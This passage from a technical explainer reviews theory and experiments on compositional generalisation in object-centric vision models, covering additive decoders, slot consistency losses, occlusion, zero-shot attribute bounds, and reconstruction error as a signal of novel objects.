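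Even seeing every element once may not be enough, because the training pictures also have to share elements. If the training set contained only the pictures (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all six elements would appear, but nobody could work out f(1, 2), because there would be no way to tell how much of each picture's brightness came from the vehicle.

### Theorems for sums of objects

In the example, the model is told which vehicle and which person each picture contains. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a model that is given only images, so the elements have to be inferred from them. This model consists of an encoder, which turns an image into latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an image.

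They assume that each image is a sum of one image per object, that different latents always give different images, and that the functions involved are smooth. The model's decoder must also be a sum and have as many latents as the true process. The training latents must form a connected region. The true decoder must also be "sufficiently nonlinear", because if it were linear, a model could mix the latents of two objects and still reconstruct every image.

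If such a model reconstructs the training images perfectly, each block of its latents describes one object. Its decoder also draws every new combination of object states correctly, if each object's state occurred somewhere in training. The theorem excludes scenes with two indistinguishable objects, because swapping them would leave the image unchanged. It also doesn't rule out impossible combinations, such as two cars in the same place.

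Lachapelle and colleagues tested compositional generalisation with images of two balls that move up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. On those missing combinations, the latents of the model with an additive decoder matched the true heights with a score of 89.5%, compared with 73.7% for the model with a non-additive decoder.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow objects to combine in other ways than by adding, but their model needs more information. It receives the true latents of every training image, and it knows the rule C that combines the separate object images:

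f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Here z₁ holds the latents of the first object and φ₁ draws that object alone. C might place one drawing on top of another. The theorem requires smooth enough functions and a starting point at which the model's separate drawings are correct. It also requires that the training data include every state that an object will take in use, and that the training scenes together show the whole of each object, even if other objects sometimes hide parts of it. Under these conditions, a model that fits the training scenes perfectly also fits every new combination.

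The experiments used images of two simple objects, each with a position, shape, size and colour. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always predicts the average image.

| Training images | Model | R², combinations as in training | R², all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one shape varies at a time | One network for the whole image | 0.948 | −0.500 |
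| The same | A separate network for each shape, with C known | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, with some positions of one shape missing | A separate network for each shape, with C known | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network had enough capacity for the task, since it reached 0.931 when its training images covered all combinations, but it didn't learn to recombine the shapes.

The last row is the closest to the case of an unseen class. The overall score fell only a little, but reconstruction failed exactly at the horizontal positions that training had skipped, even though the shape and colours were familiar. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a model built to treat all positions alike might bridge such a gap. The missing information would then come from the model's designer instead of the data, and it is hard to think of a similar rule that would supply the appearance of an unseen class such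 as camels.

### Why the encoder needs separate training

An additive decoder can draw new combinations of objects because it draws each object separately and adds the results. The encoder has to recover the separate objects from the combined image, and its ordinary training doesn't ensure that it can do this for new combinations.

In the brightness example, the decoder computes f(2, 2) from contributions it learned from other pictures. The encoder must recover a = 2 and b = 2 from the number 33, but its training covered only 20, 23, 24, 30 and 50. It could be correct on all five and still produce any output for 33.

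In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer and colleagues solve this with a compositional consistency loss. They encode two training images and build a new set of slots by taking some from each, for example the car from one image and the pedestrian from the other. The decoder draws the resulting scene, and the encoder then has to recover the slots that went into it:

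loss = average of ‖encoder(decoder(z′)) − z′‖²,

where z′ is the mixed set of slots. Because the decoder draws new combinations correctly, it can supply training images that nobody has photographed.

The theorem requires the images to meet the compositional and irreducible conditions described in the previous section. The training images must include every state of each object, and the combinations they include must form a convex region. The decoder must be additive, and also compositional on the training images. If the reconstruction error and the consistency loss reach zero, the whole autoencoder generalises to every new combination of those states.

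They tested the assumptions with Slot Attention on images of two shapes that never overlapped. "Slot accuracy" in the table is the R² for predicting an object's true properties from its slot.

| Version of Slot Attention | Slot accuracy, new combinations | Reconstruction R², new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
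| With fixed instead of random starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All four versions scored 0.99 on both measures for combinations like those in training, so testing only on these would have shown no difference between them. On new combinations, the additive decoder made little difference until the encoder also learned to handle the decoder's images.

Random mixing can produce implausible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds, and Wiedemer and colleagues expect larger applications to need a better way of choosing combinations. The mixed scenes also contain only objects from the training images, so the encoder is not trained on camels if no training image shows one.

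*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) argues that the difficulty with encoders is general. Under a compositional model of how images arise, the constraints a decoder needs are simple enough to build in, while those an encoder needs are much more complex and generally infeasible to impose through network design or a training penalty. An ordinary object detector such as Faster R-CNN is like an encoder without a decoder, since it goes directly from the image to boxes and labels, so the theorems about additive decoders don't cover it, even for new combinations of its known classes.

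### Occlusion

Objects in photographs hide one another, and the additive formula fails where they do. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 when only a car is present, 0.5 when only a pedestrian is present, and 0 when neither is. The formula predicts 0.6 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.1 when both are present, which is brighter than white, at 1. If the car is in front, the true value is 0.6.

Slot models usually deal with this through masks that a softmax normalises across slots. Each object's mask then depends on all the other slots, so the decoder is no longer additive. The additive version in the table above drops the softmax and computes each slot's mask separately. Both this study and that of Lachapelle and colleagues excluded overlapping objects when testing their theorems on two-dimensional scenes.

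The *First Principles* theorem allows occlusion, but only if the hidden parts become visible in other training images. When the two shapes were always close together, so that one always hid part of the other, R² over all combinations dropped to 0.589. The condition is not strictly necessary, since a version with transparent layers could not satisfy it but still reached 0.979.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the theory to objects that affect each other's appearance, for example through reflections. Their principle is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. One of their theorems covers images of the form

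f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K) + products of latents from different objects,

with at most two latents in each product. If the model has already separated the objects correctly on the training images, and its decoder has this form everywhere, the decoder also draws new combinations correctly.

The brightness example shows why. If a and b are quantities such as positions, a product term changes the formula to

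f(a, b) = f(a, 1) + f(1, b) − f(1, 1) + c × (a − 1) × (b − 1).

There is one more unknown, c, which one more picture determines. If f(2, 2) is 35 instead of 33, then c = 2 and f(3, 3) = 54 + 2 × 4 = 62. The value of g(4) is still unconstrained.

Ordinary occlusion still doesn't fit this form. With products of two latents, the effect of a pedestrian's colour on a pixel can change only at a constant rate as a car moves. In a real scene, the colour has its full effect until the car covers the pixel, and then it has none.

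Brady and colleagues tested how well a model separates objects, but not whether it handles new combinations. On CLEVR6, a set of artificial scenes with two to six objects and visible reflections, penalties based on the theory raised one separation score from 92.7% to 96.5% and another from 54.8% to 83.8%. Slot Attention with a standard decoder scored higher on both, at 97.0% and 95.3%, although that decoder could not reproduce the reflections.

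### Larger models and photographs

More recent work looks for the same additive structure in feature vectors instead of pixels, so object images don't have to add up. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of training data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations that training covered. Performance on new combinations improved when the training combinations were more varied, but not with more data alone. The greater variety pushed networks towards features that are a sum of separate terms, one for each concept, such as g(a) + h(b). They prove that this structure allows perfect generalisation from a few combinations. The pretrained networks DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that their features only partly have this structure.

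*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) applies the idea to classifiers. It proves that a classifier can handle any new combination of attributes that is a suitable weighted sum of the combinations seen in training, with weights that add up to 1. The formula for f(2, 2) is such a sum, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. In image tests, the method was consistently more robust to new combinations than the alternatives. However, the method requires training data with every attribute labelled, and detector annotations rarely include these labels.

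*Slot-RAE* (2026) uses slots to reconstruct real photographs from COCO and to compose new scenes by editing the slots. It measures realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. The distance was 10.11 for reconstructions and 50.04 for composed scenes. Some increase is expected because the composed scenes differ from the photographs used for comparison, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of recombining objects. Still, the scores suggest that the near-perfect results on two coloured shapes have not yet carried over to photographs.

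### Is a zebra a new combination?

The object-centric theorems don't cover zebras, even though a person who knows horses and stripes can imagine a zebra. The elements in these theorems are whole objects, and every state of each object must occur in training. A horse shape with a striped coat is a new state of one object, so a zebra counts as a new element, just like the camel.

A zebra's stripes bend around its body and follow its legs and neck, so a picture of a zebra isn't a picture of a horse plus a picture of stripes. Shape and coat therefore can't be treated as two separate elements, which would have to combine simply. By the principle in *Interaction Asymmetry*, such complex interactions make shape and coat parts of one object.

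*Learning by Analogy* (2025) has a theorem that suits this case better. The theorem treats an image as the product of a hierarchy of small steps, each with only a few inputs. A new combination is possible if the training data included each step with the inputs that the combination requires. In the paper's main example, a model can learn about "peacock eating rice" partly from "chicken eating rice". For a zebra, the training data would need to show how stripes wrap around a four-legged body, perhaps on a tiger. The fewer inputs each step has, the more often another class can supply them.

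There is also some experimental support. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, found that object-centric models can generalise to new combinations of an object's own properties as well as to new arrangements of objects. Earlier models designed to separate such properties had shown very little of this ability.

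A camel is harder to recognise from parts learned on other classes. A detector could learn the legs and tail from horses, but if it was trained on street scenes, it may never have seen a hump. Whether a class is a new combination of known parts or includes a new part therefore depends on the training set.

### Recognising a class from its description

A model that represents a zebra correctly still needs further information to name it. In zero-shot learning with attributes, this information comes from a written description. A developer trains detectors for attributes such as "striped" and "four-legged" on known classes, then adds a table that lists the attributes of the unseen classes. A striped, four-legged animal with a mane matches the row for "zebra".

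Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, separate two sources of error. The attribute detectors may fail on the new classes, or the class-attribute matrix, which gives the share of objects in each class that have each attribute, may not distinguish one class from another. They bound only the error from the second source, assuming that the shares are correct and that the attribute detectors never make mistakes.

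The table leaves open how attributes occur together, so many distributions of objects fit it. For each of these, there is a best possible rule for assigning classes. Mazzetto and colleagues define Q as the error of that best rule on the least favourable distribution. No method can guarantee an error below Q from the table alone. For two equally common classes,

Q = ½ × (1 − largest difference between the classes in the share of any one attribute).

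Suppose stripes are visible on 96% of zebras and 2% of horses. The difference is 0.94, so Q is 3%.

The paper gives an example in which two classes share a description. Each class has two attributes, say horns and stripes, and each attribute is visible in half of the objects of either class. The same table fits both of these cases:

| | Objects of class A | Objects of class B | Lowest possible error |
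|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | Half have both attributes, half have neither | Half have only horns, half have only stripes | 0% |
| Unfavourable case | Half have both attributes, half have neither | Half have both attributes, half have neither | 50% |

Counting the attributes identifies the class in the favourable case, but in the unfavourable case the classes have identical attributes. The table doesn't show which case applies, so no method is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, and the formula gives Q = ½ × (1 − 0) = 50%.

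More attributes don't necessarily improve the guarantee. Suppose three attributes each occur in 80% of one class and 20% of the other. If they occur independently within each class, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. But they might always be present or absent together, as when a front view of a camel hides several of them at once. The second and third attributes would then add nothing, and the error would be 20%, the same as Q.

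The bound is tight. For two classes, a rule that uses only the attribute with the largest difference has an error of exactly Q on every distribution that fits the table. For more classes, Mazzetto and colleagues prove that some randomised rule never has an expected error above Q. They compute Q with a linear program whose size doubles with each added attribute. With 10 classes and 15 attributes, it has more than 327,680 variables.

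Q limits the error a method can guarantee, so actual errors can be lower than Q when attributes occur together in a helpful way. On real images, however, errors could be much higher than Q. Mazzetto and colleagues compared Q with several methods on standard datasets and think the gap arose mainly because the attribute detectors worked less well on the new classes. On artificial data generated from the least favourable distribution, with this problem removed, the errors were close to Q. The formula for two classes also helped predict which classes would be confused. It gave high values within groups of similar classes, such as animals or vehicles, and two of the methods made many of their errors within those groups.

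The error of the attribute detectors has no comparable bound without strong assumptions. A "striped" detector trained on shirts may not respond to a zebra. According to Mazzetto and colleagues, Romera-Paredes and Torr showed in 2015 that the error can be arbitrarily large when the attribute vectors of the seen and unseen classes are orthogonal. For example, if the seen classes have only wheels and windows and the unseen classes have only fur and humps, training provides no examples of fur or humps.

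An earlier guarantee, by Palatucci and colleagues in 2009, did allow for errors in the attribute detectors. Their method assigned each object to the class whose description was closest to the detected attributes. If any two descriptions differ in at least five attributes, the correct class is still closest after two mistakes. The proof assumed that every object of a class has exactly the same attributes, that the detectors can learn each attribute independently, and that the classes are a random sample from some distribution. The last assumption fails when a developer trains a detector on vehicles and then has to handle animals.

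All these guarantees require a correct description of the unseen class. Someone must have thought of zebras and entered their attributes, much as the user of an open-vocabulary detector must supply a name. If the attribute table has no row for camels, the method will assign a camel to one of the classes listed there.

A system that has descriptions of only the known classes can still detect some new ones. Suppose every horse is four-legged and unstriped, every tiger is four-legged and striped, and the attribute detectors are perfect. A two-legged object then cannot belong to either class, so the system can flag it as new. But a camel matches the description of a horse, and a zebra matches that of a tiger, so the system would flag neither. In practice, it would also classify a horse in a striped blanket as a tiger.

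### Failed reconstruction as a novelty signal

A similar test might work with images. If a model can draw every combination of known elements, a picture it can't draw must contain a new element. In the brightness example, the nine combinations have brightnesses of 20, 23, 24, 30, 33, 34, 50, 53 and 54. A picture with a brightness of 40 matches none of them, so it must contain a new element.

The theorem about additive decoders in *Provable Compositional Generalization* supports this reasoning. Under its assumptions, each new combination has a setting of the known slots that reproduces it exactly. A system could search for the best setting and flag the image if an error remained. It would have to restrict the search to slot values that occurred for known objects, since other values might produce a camel. It would also have to search instead of just using the encoder's first output.

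The guarantee would work in only one direction. If the camel with person 1 had a brightness of 33, it would look exactly like vehicle 2 with person 2. A full image consists of many numbers instead of one, so an exact match is much less likely, but the theorem doesn't rule out a close one.

There is some experimental evidence that reconstruction error can signal unfamiliar inputs. In the *First Principles* experiment with missing positions, the error was high where the positions were new and low elsewhere. Dittadi and colleagues also found that, in many cases where one object had a new colour or style, the error rose significantly while the models separated the objects almost as well as before. In those cases, a system could still isolate the unfamiliar object and measure the error in its slot.

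The evidence against it is stronger. Standard Slot Attention also failed to reconstruct new combinations of known objects. In experiments by Wiedemer and colleagues, the share of variation that its reconstructions missed rose from 1% on familiar combinations to 29% on new ones. With all three changes, the share missed on new combinations was still 8%. A novelty score based on this error could raise a false alarm just because a known car and a known pedestrian appeared in a new arrangement. Conformal ranking would not prevent this, because scenes with new combinations are not exchangeable with reference scenes that lack them.

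Unfamiliar objects can also have a low reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder may perfectly reconstruct an input far from all its training data. Suppose two features of known objects are always nearly equal, and an autoencoder stores only their average and returns it for both. It reconstructs a known object at (2, 2.2) as (2.1, 2.1), with a squared error of 0.02. It reconstructs an unknown object at (100, 100) with no error, so the unknown object looks more familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, also warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

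On photographs, reconstruction errors are large even for familiar objects. *Slot-RAE* had the most accurate reconstructions among the object-centric models in its comparison on COCO, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.93 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 20% of the full brightness range. An object from an unseen class, such as a camel, would have to raise the error well beyond this level to stand out. A test of this would also need to include known objects in new arrangements, to show that the camel and not the arrangement raises the error.
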